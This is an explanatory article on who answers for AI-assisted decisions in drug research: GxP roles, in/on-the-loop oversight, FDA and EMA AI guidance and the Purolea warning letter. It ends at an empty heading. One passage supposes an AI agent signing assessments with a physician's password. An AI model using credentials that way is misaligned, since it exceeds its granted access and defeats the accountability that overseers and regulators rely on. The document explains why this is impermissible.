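# Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions in regulated research

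## What does it mean to keep a named person accountable?

Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions is the principle that an identifiable, qualified person answers for a decision even when an artificial intelligence (AI) system supplied the prediction, ranking, draft or recommendation behind it. The principle is especially important in regulated research, meaning research that must follow legally enforced rules of conduct, mainly the laboratory, clinical and manufacturing work behind medicines. The law makes certain people responsible for certain decisions, such as whether a volunteer may enter a trial or whether a batch of a drug may leave the factory. AI systems now advise on many of these decisions, and regulators have mostly responded that a human must stay "in the loop". People use that phrase for several arrangements and for more than one reason.

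Suppose a participant in a drug trial is hospitalised with liver failure in the sixth week of treatment. Trial rules class this as a serious adverse event. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report on AI in drug-safety monitoring by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence in someone who has received a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. The event counts as an adverse reaction only if a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. An AI tool finds in the case report that the participant was also taking high doses of paracetamol, and marks the event "unrelated to study drug". A physician opens the case, sees the mark and a short rationale, and must sign the assessment.

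The physician's signature affects how soon regulators learn of a reaction. If the physician signs "related", and the reaction is not one already described for the drug, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for starting, managing and financing the trial) must alert regulators. The usual deadline is fifteen days, or seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. If the physician signs "unrelated", the case goes into the trial database for periodic review, and the other participants keep taking the drug.

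Tools of roughly this kind exist. CIOMS describes a statistical model, published by Cherkas and colleagues in 2022, that was trained on 50,000 cases from a pharmaceutical company's safety database and tested on 20,000 more. Medical experts had already assessed all the cases. The model's sensitivity was 0.900 and its positive predictive value 0.778. If "related" is the positive class, as seems likely, the model identified 90% of the events that the experts had called related, and the experts agreed with about 78% of its "related" classifications. The physician's problem in the example is the remaining 10%, the events that an expert would link to the drug and the tool would not. But a disagreement does not prove the tool wrong, because the experts used overall clinical judgement, and CIOMS notes that such judgements vary. The developers also used only cases from medicines already on sale, which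 CIOMS treats as lower in risk, whereas it lists clinical trial cases among the high-risk contexts.

### Task, responsibility, accountability and liability

The physician's signature combines four things that are worth distinguishing, including the task and the responsibility for it. The task is to read the hospital record, check whether the timing fits, and look for another cause. In the example, the tool has done most of this. Responsibility is the obligation to see that someone does the task properly. It is fixed in advance and attached to a role, so the physician can hand over the reading and still hold that obligation.

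Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. For example, an inspector might ask two years later why nobody reported a liver failure, and will want more of an explanation than the software's output. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. It can fall on a party that did nothing wrong, as when a sponsor has agreed to compensate injured participants regardless of fault.

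Being able to explain a decision, being sanctioned for it and compensating anyone it harms are separate matters, with or without AI. A physician who weighed the paracetamol evidence carefully but was mistaken can give a good account of the decision and may face no sanction, while the sponsor's insurer still pays the participant. A physician who signed forty cases in an hour without opening them, and happened to be right about every one, has caused no harm that anyone could claim for, but cannot explain those decisions to the inspector.

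Official texts do not always distinguish accountability from responsibility and liability. CIOMS's definition of accountability includes "clearly defined roles, responsibilities and liability" for organisations, individuals or both. The report also makes different parties accountable in different places. A key message assigns accountability to the organisation that owns and operates the AI system. In the description of sign-off before deployment, a drug-safety expert typically becomes accountable for the system's results. In a worked example about a document-search tool built on a large language model, "regulatory accountability" lies with the user, who has to verify the content. These statements are compatible if the first concerns the decision to run the tool, the second the decision to accept its general performance, and the third the decision to rely on a particular output. If a procedure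 states only that "the organisation is accountable", the physician in the example has to guess which of those decisions they will have to defend.

### Why the rules attach decisions to people

Regulated research works under a family of "good practice" rules known as GxP, where the x stands for the field.

- Good laboratory practice (GLP) covers how laboratories plan, perform, record and report non-clinical safety studies, such as toxicity tests in animals.
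- Good clinical practice (GCP) covers trials in people, and aims to protect the participants and make the results credible.
- Good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers the production and quality control of medicines, including the batches that supply trials.
- Good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP) covers the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines, chiefly once they are on the market.

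The liver failure falls under GCP because it happened in a trial, although assessing it looks much the same as in pharmacovigilance.

Rules differ on which roles carry which duties, but the reasons for naming people are fairly constant. One reason is that a name lets others trace the decision. An inspector who finds a doubtful entry needs to know who made it, when, and in what capacity. The US rules on electronic records, for example, require a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Stating the meaning distinguishes approval from authorship, since the person who approves an assessment need not be the person who wrote it.

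Another reason to hold a named person accountable is that a person can be qualified to make the decision. Medical training does not guarantee that a doctor will be right about a particular patient's liver, but it gives a regulator grounds to trust the doctor's judgement before any case arises. A person can also be sanctioned. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can bar an investigator, the person responsible for running a trial at a site, from receiving experimental drugs for repeatedly or deliberately breaking the rules. Professional bodies can withdraw a licence.

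An AI system meets some of these conditions better than others. Software can log every input and output, which is a more complete record than any physician keeps. But a log doesn't show why a model produced an output, and CIOMS cautions that the techniques for explaining opaque models return only plausible hypotheses. Physicians may also tidy up their reasons afterwards, but an inspector can question them and hold them to their answers. Testing a model before use is roughly equivalent to professional qualification, but sanctions have no equivalent. A company can retrain a model or switch it off, and the model loses no licence, income or reputation. CIOMS states flatly that AI systems cannot be held accountable and does not argue the point at length. The best argument for it is probably that AI systems have nothing to sanction.

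A named person is needed even though GxP rules bind organisations and regulators can fine a company or halt its trial. Inside a large company, it is easy for everyone to assume that somebody else looked at the case. Naming one physician gives at least one person a reason to look and gives the inspector someone to ask.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms for the physician's position come from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which a group of outside experts wrote for the Commission. These non-binding guidelines name three approaches to human oversight. A footnote in the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper of the same date, defines them.

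With a human in the loop, a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system, which according to the footnote is "in many cases" neither possible nor desirable. The physician who rules on each adverse event before the assessment takes effect is in the loop. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor its operation. Here the tool would file its own assessments, and a safety physician would watch the trends, pull samples and step in if something looked wrong. A human in command can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide whether, when and how to use it. The sponsor's head of drug safety is in command when ruling that the tool may handle reports on marketed medicines but not trial cases.

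The arrangements can coexist, since a sponsor needs someone in command whether its physicians are in the loop or on it. They also overlap, because the footnote includes the ability to override a decision in command, while many readers would expect it under "in the loop".

Small differences in wording also matter. CIOMS, citing the guidelines, defines human in the loop as the *capability* for human intervention in every decision cycle. The Commission's policy paper says "the human intervention" without mentioning capability, which means the physician acts on every case. Under the CIOMS definition, the physician only has to be able to intervene, so a screen that automatically files "unrelated" unless someone objects within a day might qualify.

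The meaning of "on the loop" is even less stable, and CIOMS's report uses the term in two senses. In the executive summary, it means that the machine makes a decision by itself, or returns a result, and a human checks it. Chapter 4 follows the Commission's definition, in which the human can intervene in the design and monitors the system in operation. In the liver failure case, the tool returned "unrelated" and a physician checked it, so the physician is on the loop by the executive summary's definition. Under chapter 4, the physician is in the loop, because they can change this particular decision before it takes effect.

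The executive summary's wording was not a last-minute slip, since it was already in the draft that CIOMS put out for public comment. Eglovitch (2025) quoted it from that draft in May, in *International group proposes best practices for AI in pharmacovigilance*. According to Chapter 4, the boundaries of the terms vary between sources, and organisations may apply them differently. A sponsor could therefore write "human on the loop" into its procedures and mean either that a physician looks at each result or that no physician sees most of them. The Commission's sense is more useful because it separates systems in which a person can intervene in every decision before it takes effect from systems that run by themselves while a person monitors them, and an inspector would care about that difference. Even then, an inspector will learn more from a procedure that specifies who sees which cases, when,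 and with what power to change them than from any of the three labels.

### Better decisions, or someone to answer for them

People give two reasons, often together, for keeping a human involved in AI-assisted decisions. The performance claim is that a human check improves decisions, and the answerability claim is that a human must answer for a decision whether or not the check improves it. CIOMS makes both claims in one sentence, saying that human oversight helps to optimise the performance of AI systems and increases trustworthiness and accountability.

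Experiments can test the performance claim by giving the same cases to the tool alone, to physicians alone and to physicians with the tool, and counting the errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also bases its working definition of human oversight on performance, treating oversight as effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. It distinguishes increasingly demanding ways of achieving this: people may take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, detect and override its errors, or judge so well when to rely on it that human and machine together outperform either alone. A signature that never changes an outcome achieves none of these. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. CIOMS also accepts that human review alone does not guarantee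 accurate outputs.

The answerability claim rests on what a sponsor owes the participant with liver failure and on what an inspector needs to do the job, so no error count could settle it. Even if physicians added nothing to the tool's accuracy, the participant could still reasonably expect a person to explain why the trial continued.

The two claims have different implications once a tool outperforms the people checking it. The performance claim alone implies that the check should be reduced or removed. CIOMS leans this way when it advises against spending experts' time on tasks that a machine already handles well, and when it allows companies to reduce human checks gradually as confidence in a system grows. The answerability claim still requires a named person, but it does not obviously require a physician to review every case. The person who approved the tool for trial cases and monitors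 its performance could be answerable for the decisions. Accountability therefore justifies requiring a human in the loop only when combined with the performance claim or with a rule that assigns each decision to a particular person.

The claims are also partly connected. Someone who expects to face questions has a reason to read the hospital record carefully, so answerability may improve performance. It is also hard to justify calling a person to account for a check that could not have caught the error. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and so creates an illusion of control. In the example, agency would mean that the physician can see the hospital record as well as the tool's summary, has time to read the record, and can overrule the mark. Without those conditions, an inspector can still identify who signed, but will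 learn very little from questioning that person about why the liver failure went unreported.

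## Whom do research rules already name, and for what?

Rules that assign a decision to a particular person or group are decades older than today's AI systems, and they apply no matter who or what prepared the decision. For medicines, these rules cover laboratory safety studies, ethical review, trials in people, manufacture, and safety monitoring after approval. Depending on the stage, the law names an individual, a committee, a department or a whole company.

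### The study director

The US rules on good laboratory practice, Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), apply to the animal studies that normally precede trials in people. They require the laboratory's management to designate a study director before each study begins. Section 58.33, reproduced in the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance*, requires the director to be a scientist or other professional with suitable education, training and experience, who "represents the single point of study control". The director has overall responsibility for the technical conduct of the study and for interpreting, analysing, documenting and reporting the results. If software grades liver slides for signs of damage, the study director is still responsible for how the final report interprets the grades.

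A quality assurance unit, independent of the people running the study, inspects the work at intervals and compares the final report with the raw data. FDA inspectors may ask when the unit inspected and who did it, but the rules exempt its findings from routine inspection, presumably so that the unit can criticise freely.

Part 58 lets the FDA disqualify a testing facility but has no matching procedure for the study director who signs for the study, so the director has more to fear from the employer than from the regulator. According to the FDA's training slides on the rules, a facility can be disqualified only if it broke the rules, the breach damaged the validity of its studies, and milder measures have failed or probably would. The agency may then re-examine every application that relies on the facility's work, according to *§ 58.210 Actions upon disqualification* in the eCFR, the government's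 online edition of the regulations.

### The ethics committee

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve a trial before any participant enters it. The international standard is the E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practice from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical rules. ICH (2026) recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside medical science and one who is independent of the trial site. Together, the members need the qualifications to judge the proposal's science, medicine and ethics.

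Members should vote only if they are independent of the investigator and the sponsor and took part in the review and discussion. The guideline does not specify how much of the protocol, the trial's written plan, each member must read. A member who relied on an AI summary and then joined the discussion could apparently still vote.

The committee is accountable as a body, so although it must keep minutes and give written reasons for its decisions, no single member has to defend them. US rules make a partial exception for minor changes and some low-risk research, which the chair or a designated experienced member may approve alone, but only the full committee can reject a study. Under Part 56 of Title 21, the FDA can stop a failing committee from approving new studies or stop enrolment in existing ones, and in serious cases can disqualify the committee or its parent institution.

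### The investigator

The law places the most personal responsibility on the investigator. Section 312.60 of Title 21, in the FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators*, makes the investigator responsible for following the investigational plan and the regulations, for controlling the experimental drug, and for protecting the rights, safety and welfare of the participants in their care. Under section 312.53, quoted in the Association of Clinical Research Professionals' *The Clinical Research Investigator* (2022), sponsors must choose investigators "qualified by training and experience as appropriate experts to investigate the drug".

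An investigator need not be a doctor. Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators and Sites Answers Questions About Good Clinical Practice* explains that when the investigator isn't one, a physician (or a dentist, in some studies) must either be a sub-investigator or be named in the trial application as the person responsible for giving the drug and evaluating patients' safety.

When a team runs an FDA-regulated trial, the investigator is the team's responsible leader, so responsibility stays with one person. Kleppinger (2018) told trainees in the FDA's course for investigators that a site may have co-investigators for its own needs but not for regulatory purposes. Rules can be looser for research outside the FDA's remit. HHS's *Attachment C*, a document from an advisory committee to the US health department, notes that the general US rule on human research, which mainly covers federally funded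 work, does not directly address investigators' responsibilities.

Before joining a US drug trial, the investigator signs Form FDA 1572. By signing, the investigator promises, among other things, to follow the protocol, conduct or supervise the trial personally, report adverse events, and make sure everyone who assists understands their obligations. The form includes a warning that a wilfully false statement is a crime.

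In the liver failure example, the investigator makes a judgement before the sponsor's physician does. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 312.64 Investigator reports* (2011) requires the investigator to report any serious adverse event to the sponsor immediately, whether or not it seems related to the drug, and to assess whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The eCFR defines "reasonable possibility" as evidence to suggest a causal relationship, which is a lower bar than showing that the drug was the cause. High doses of paracetamol would not by themselves rule out that possibility.

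When the investigator and the sponsor disagree about whether an event is related to the drug, the outcome depends on the jurisdiction. An older ICH guideline on urgent safety reports, E2A, treats an event as a suspected reaction if either the reporting clinician or the sponsor suspects a link, so a sponsor's "unrelated" assessment could not override an investigator's "related" one. The US rules leave the final judgement about reporting to the sponsor.

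Disqualification of an investigator closely follows the pattern of accountability. The FDA sends written notice of the complaint, and the investigator may respond in writing or at an informal conference. If the agency rejects the explanation, the investigator can have a hearing before the commissioner decides whether to disqualify them. After a disqualification, the agency examines each application that contains the investigator's data to see whether the remaining data still support the drug.

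### The sponsor

Section 312.50 (reproduced on the legal-text site CustomsMobile) makes the sponsor, usually a company, responsible for selecting qualified investigators, monitoring the trial properly, and promptly informing the FDA and all investigators of significant new risks. If a sponsor fails in these duties, the FDA can suspend the trial or terminate permission to run it.

Even so, the FDA's *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 4* requires an application to start trials to include the name and title of the person who will monitor the trials and of whoever will review and evaluate safety information. The physician who signs off an adverse event as "unrelated" to the drug may therefore be on file with the agency, or may work for someone who is.

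When a trial has several sponsors, ICH expects them to divide the responsibilities in a written agreement. Any responsibility the agreement does not assign lies with all of them.

### Making the drug and watching it afterwards

US drug manufacturing law names a department, the quality control unit. Under the eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, this unit has the responsibility and authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labelling and finished drugs, and all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. Under the eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, it must also review and approve a batch's production records before the company releases the batch. Staff need suitable education, training or experience, but no particular degree. In a small firm, one person may be the whole unit. Most drugs made for the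 earliest trials in people are exempt from these detailed rules, but the general statutory duty of good manufacturing practice still applies to them.

A drug made in breach of the rules is legally "adulterated", even if nobody finds anything wrong with it, and the government can seize it or ask a court to halt production. Most of these consequences fall on the company, but the government can also prosecute its leaders. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem.

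Directive 2001/83/EC, the European Union's main law on medicines, requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. This person usually needs a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine or a related science, plus two years of practical experience. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that it meets the law's requirements. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation extends this duty to batches for trials. Other people may do the underlying checks. Under the EU's manufacturing guidance, the Qualified Person may rely on the company's quality system but must have continuing assurance that it is reliable. Member states can suspend a Qualified Person who is under investigation for neglecting these duties.

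Once a medicine is on the EU market, the company must also have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who lives and works in the EU and sets up and maintains the company's safety-monitoring system. This person must have adequate knowledge of the field and, if not medically trained, the help of someone who is. The qualified person is responsible for the system as a whole and isn't expected to read every report, so the role is closer to that of the human in command or on the loop than to that of the physician who signs each case.

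The table compares who has to make each decision with who mainly bears the regulator's sanction.

| Decision or duty | Who makes or signs it | Who mainly bears the sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and report an animal safety study (US) | Study director | Laboratory: disqualification |
| Approve a trial | Ethics committee, by vote | Committee or institution: limits on its work, disqualification |
| Run a trial at a site | Investigator | Investigator: disqualification |
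| Monitor a trial and report its risks | Sponsor, through staff it names | Sponsor: suspension of the trial |
| Release a batch (US) | Quality control unit | Company: seizure, court order |
| Certify a batch (EU) | Qualified Person | Qualified Person: suspension; company: loss of its licence |
| Maintain the safety-monitoring system (EU) | Qualified person for pharmacovigilance | Company: fines |

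Only the investigator and the EU's Qualified Person clearly both make the decision and can be personally sanctioned by a regulator for it. In the other roles, the person who accepts an AI system's output mostly risks displeasing their employer, while the regulator acts against an organisation. If people check AI output carefully because they could be personally sanctioned, the rules give some decision-makers less reason to check than others.

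### What people can hand over

ICH allows investigators and sponsors to hand trial activities to others, but they keep overall responsibility. Investigators may delegate activities to "other persons or parties", and sponsors may transfer theirs to service providers such as contract research organisations, which run trials on sponsors' behalf. A nurse can lead the consent discussion, a pharmacist can manage the drug supply and a coordinator can file safety reports. The investigator must make sure that these people are qualified and properly informed, oversee their work in proportion to the risk, and normally keep a record of who does what.

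Some things stay where they are:

- A physician who is an investigator or sub-investigator keeps responsibility for trial-related medical decisions. Dentists or other professionals may fill this role where appropriate and where local rules allow.
- The investigator has the final say on whether a service provider is suitable to support them, even if the sponsor found the provider.
- The investigator must review, in good time, any data that could affect a participant's eligibility, treatment or safety, including laboratory results and scans that specialists read elsewhere.
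- The sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for everything that it transfers, must oversee important work that a contractor passes on to a subcontractor, and retains any activity that the written agreement leaves out.

US law divides responsibility between sponsor and contractor differently. Under section 312.52 (reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 312.52*), a sponsor may transfer *responsibility* for any or all of its obligations to a contract research organisation, which must then comply with the regulations itself and faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would. The transfer must be in writing, and the sponsor keeps any obligation the document does not cover. A software company that sells the sponsor a subscription to an AI tool without such a document takes on none of the sponsor's obligations to the FDA.

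ICH defines a service provider as a person or organisation, which excludes software. An AI tool is more naturally read as a computerised system, which people use rather than delegate to. A nurse who takes on a delegated task needs education, training and an entry in the delegation record, whereas a computerised system must be validated, meaning there is documented evidence that it meets its requirements and performs consistently for its intended purpose, with more testing where more is at stake.

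The ICH guideline allows validated systems to do a great deal. It mentions randomisation, dosing and dose reductions as functions that need particular care in testing, and it allows for data corrections that a computerised system makes by itself. The sponsor should keep a record of the important systems it deploys, including each system's validation status and the person or party responsible for managing it. For an AI tool, this record identifies who manages the tool, but not who is accountable for its conclusion about a particular participant's liver.

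The guideline does not require a human to inspect every output either. Its new Annex 2, which covers trials with remote visits, routine-care settings or data from ordinary health records, allows investigator oversight to range from direct supervision to a review of the records alone, depending on the risks. The annex takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. An investigator might reasonably check a sample of the visit reminders that an AI system sends out, whereas a decision to keep someone on a drug after liver failure is a medical one, and a physician has to take responsibility for it. (Guidance written specifically for AI adds conditions of its own.)

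ICH asks investigators to have enough time to conduct the trial properly, and overseeing work takes some of that time. An investigator who accepts a tool that produces more output than the site can review has trouble meeting this existing requirement, however well the tool performs.

### What a signature asserts

ICH defines a signature as a mark that an individual makes, adopts or authorises to show "expression of will", and that lets others establish who signed. Under this definition, an AI system cannot sign a form, though it may fill in every other field.

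A signature means different things on different documents. The study director of an animal study formally starts it by signing the protocol and ends it by signing the final report. An investigator who signs a trial protocol confirms an agreement with the sponsor. An investigator or delegated staff member who signs a consent form attests that the explanation was accurate, that the participant apparently understood it, and that the participant agreed freely. ICH says the person who conducted the consent discussion should sign. Videos and interactive tools may supply information, but if a chatbot conducted the entire discussion, nobody could give this signature.

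Part 11 of Title 21 adds rules meant to make electronic signatures as binding as handwritten ones. Each signature must belong to one person, whose identity the organisation has verified, and the organisation may never reassign it. A signature that does not use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password, and only its owner may use it. The system must link each signature to its record so that nobody can copy it onto another. Organisations also need written policies that hold people accountable for actions taken under their signatures. In training slides, the FDA also lists controls on electronic records and signatures among the investigator's responsibilities.

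These rules affect how AI agents can be used, since an agent can operate software much as an employee would. An agent that logged in with a physician's password and signed assessments would appear to breach Part 11, even if the physician had agreed and every assessment was correct. There would appear to be no breach if the agent only prepared the assessments and the physician signed them.

A valid signature is weak evidence that the signer thought about the case. Part 11's requirements establish who signed, when and in what capacity, but not what the signer looked at first. The audit trail, a protected log of who did what in a system and when, can help. ICH expects systems to record workflow steps as well as changes to data, so a sponsor could log whether the physician opened the hospital record before signing. The time stamps would also show if a physician had signed forty cases in an hour.

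### The Purolea letter

On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, applying the quality unit's duties to documents that AI agents had written. Purolea made homeopathic products, which US law regulates as drugs. FDA investigators had inspected the site from 28 to 30 October 2025.

According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each product. The investigators also found that the firm had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means establishing that the process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The firm replied that it had not known validation was legally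 required, because the AI agent had never told it.

The FDA called this overreliance on AI. It treated the failure to review the AI-generated documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. It cited 21 CFR 211.100, on production and process controls, for the missing validation. Purolea had already stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, the FDA requires "an authorized human representative" of the quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The FDA based that requirement on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the general statutory duty to follow good manufacturing practice.

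The firm had many problems besides its use of AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes and did not test its ingredients adequately. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of the products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, were also unapproved new drugs. AI probably did not cause most of these problems, and the firm would probably have received the letter without it.

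Manufacturing Chemist reported that the letter is believed to be the first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a deficiency in manufacturing practice. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. The FDA's wording sets conditions for using AI but does not forbid it, and an attorney told Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, that the agency did not object to the use of AI as such.

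The FDA relied on existing rules, under which the quality unit would have had the same duty to approve or reject the procedures if a consultant had written them or the owner had copied them from a website. The same logic should apply to research, where the investigator and the sponsor remain responsible for work that others prepare. The FDA would probably not excuse an investigator who enrolled an ineligible participant because software had marked that person eligible, just as it did not excuse Purolea.

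The validation failure is more instructive than the unread documents because the AI's error was an omission. A reviewer can find every line of a procedure correct and still not notice that a step is missing, unless they already know that the law requires it. Human clearance therefore protects very little if the reviewer learned the rules from the same AI system. The FDA's demand for an "authorized" reviewer does not by itself solve this, although the agency also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant if it resumes production.

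The Purolea letter is a weak precedent for research. A warning letter sets out the FDA's view of one company's violations and does not bind a court. This one involved no trial or participants, and the AI agents drafted paperwork rather than judging eligibility or assessing adverse events. The FDA does use warning letters in research too. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA warning letters target marketers of unapproved weight loss drugs*, reported that some letters published that same month were for failure to follow trial protocols. But Purolea was an easy case because the firm had not reviewed the documents at all. The FDA did not have to decide how carefully a reviewer must check AI output, or what to do when a competent, careful reviewer still misses an error.

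## What do medicines regulators require when AI advises?

Regulators have begun to write documents specifically about AI, most of which are drafts or advice. Some address how carefully people must check AI output. The documents leave the existing duties of investigators, sponsors and quality units in place, and focus on what a company should find out about a model and its users before anyone relies on the result.

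### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The decisions may be the FDA's, such as whether to approve the drug, or the company's, such as whether to release a batch. The draft excludes drug discovery and tools that only save work, such as software that drafts a submission, as long as those tools do not affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study. The tool that marked the liver failure "unrelated" would probably be covered, because its output could keep a reaction from being reported to the regulator.

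The FDA wants companies to show that a model is credible for a particular context of use, meaning the model's stated role and scope in answering a specific question. A model might be credible for sorting reports about a drug that has been on sale for twenty years, but not for judging events in a drug's first trial. To establish credibility, the company should:

1. define the question that the model will help to answer;
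2. define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the question;
3. assess the model risk;
4. plan how to establish the model's credibility, with stricter tests for higher risks;
5. carry out the plan;
6. report the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

The plan in step 4 should describe the model, the data used to develop it, and how it was trained and tested. The test data should be independent of the development data, for example from a different trial, and the company should report performance with confidence intervals. The FDA may ask for very little of this if the model is low-risk, but for everything on its list and more if the risk is high.

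If the model is inadequate at step 7, the company can add other kinds of evidence or more development data, test more rigorously, introduce controls or change the modelling approach. Otherwise it has to revise the proposed use or abandon it. A model that passes can still deteriorate when its input data begin to differ from its training data, so the FDA also recommends monitoring, again in proportion to the risk.

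### Model influence and decision consequence

The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to a bad outcome. To assess it, the company independently rates model influence and decision consequence, and the risk rises with either. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking its probability into account.

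The FDA illustrates this with two imaginary drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor wants to use an AI model to predict which participants are at low risk, based on baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that they can go home. The model's prediction alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from proper treatment. Together, these make the model risk high.

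An AI system uses images to check the fill level of every vial of Drug B. The consequence of a mistake is again high, since a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of each batch before release. This independent check makes the model's influence low, and the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

A physician could do for Drug A what the sample does for Drug B. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction, and that the model wrongly classes 10% of those 50 as low risk. The sponsor adds a physician who reviews each participant's history and laboratory results, and it sends people home only if the physician and the model both consider them low risk. The expected number of vulnerable participants who go home is then

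50 × 0.10 × p

where p is the probability that the physician clears someone whom the model has wrongly cleared.

- With the model alone, p is in effect 1, and five vulnerable participants go home.
- If the physician judges first, without seeing the model's output, and misses one vulnerable participant in five whatever the model does, p is 0.2 and one goes home.
- If the physician sees the model's answer first and goes along with nine in ten of its errors, p is 0.9 and the average is 4.5.

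The physician who judges before seeing the model's answer supplies independent evidence, so the model has less influence on the decision. The decision consequence stays high, because the FDA wants companies to rate it regardless of how they use the model. If the model's influence fell to low, the model risk would be medium, as for Drug B. The physician who sees the model's answer first supplies very little evidence, although a procedure could describe either physician as a human in the loop. In practice, even a physician who judges first would make some of the same errors as the model, since both rely on the same laboratory results, and p would probably be above 0.2. The extra check also adds false alarms, and a false alarm from either the physician or the model keeps a participant in hospital for a day.

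The FDA's draft advises that where a use involves a "human in the loop", the sponsor should evaluate the performance of the human-AI team and not just the model in isolation. For Drug A, that means measuring p instead of assuming it. This matters because a lower risk rating means less testing and documentation, which gives the sponsor a motive to count its reviewers as independent evidence. The draft has no formula for rating the model's influence and relies on the judgement of the sponsor and the agency.

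The draft refers drug manufacturers to the existing duties of the quality control unit and states that sponsors remain responsible for safety reporting whatever technology they use. It does not assign any new decisions to named people.

The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* and a timeline in Drug Discovery News, and it probably remains one. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the commissioner who had championed AI at the agency, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, listed as a contact in the 2025 draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led and governed the agency's AI work. Under an executive order, FDA (2026) now uses "super intelligence" for what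 the draft calls artificial intelligence.

### Europe's reflection paper and the shared principles

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, set out its view in a reflection paper on AI in September 2024. The EMA singles out uses with "high patient risk", where the system affects patients' safety, and uses with "high regulatory impact", where it substantially affects a regulator's decision. A model that sets doses for trial participants carries high patient risk. A model that analyses the results of a drug's main trial may not endanger participants, but it has high regulatory impact if approval depends on the analysis. The FDA's draft would cover both cases, but it combines the severity of a mistake and the weight of the model's evidence into one rating, whereas the EMA's terms separate harm to participants from harm to the evidence. According to the EMA,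 the company that applies for or owns the marketing authorisation is responsible for ensuring that its models and data are fit for purpose.

The two agencies then agreed on ten principles, which appear in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Each is at most a few sentences long. Several restate ideas from the earlier texts, such as a clear context of use and oversight in proportion to risk. Others cover data records, sound model design, monitoring over time and plain-language information for users and patients.

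Principle 8 applies most directly to the human reviewer. It calls for performance assessments of the complete system, "including human-AI interactions". For example, the sensitivity of the causality model that CIOMS describes measures the software alone. An assessment under principle 8 would also give the same cases to physicians who could see the software's classification and rationale, and count how many related events they missed. The physicians could miss more or fewer than the software did, so a sponsor cannot judge the complete system from the software's score alone.

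None of the ten principles requires a named person to answer for a decision. The first calls for "human-centric" values, and the fifth calls for expertise in both the technology and its context of use. A company could supply that expertise without deciding who has the final say. The third comes closest because it requires adherence to existing standards, including GxP, which assign some duties to specific people. For example, a company that used AI to help release batches in the EU would still need a Qualified Person. Where GxP leaves a duty with the company as a whole, the principles don't assign it to an individual.

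The EMA and the FDA are also preparing a shared glossary. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of the European network's steering group on data, mention about 50 terms under review and publication planned for the last quarter of the year. A common definition of "human on the loop" would be useful because CIOMS uses the phrase in two senses.

### Draft Annex 22

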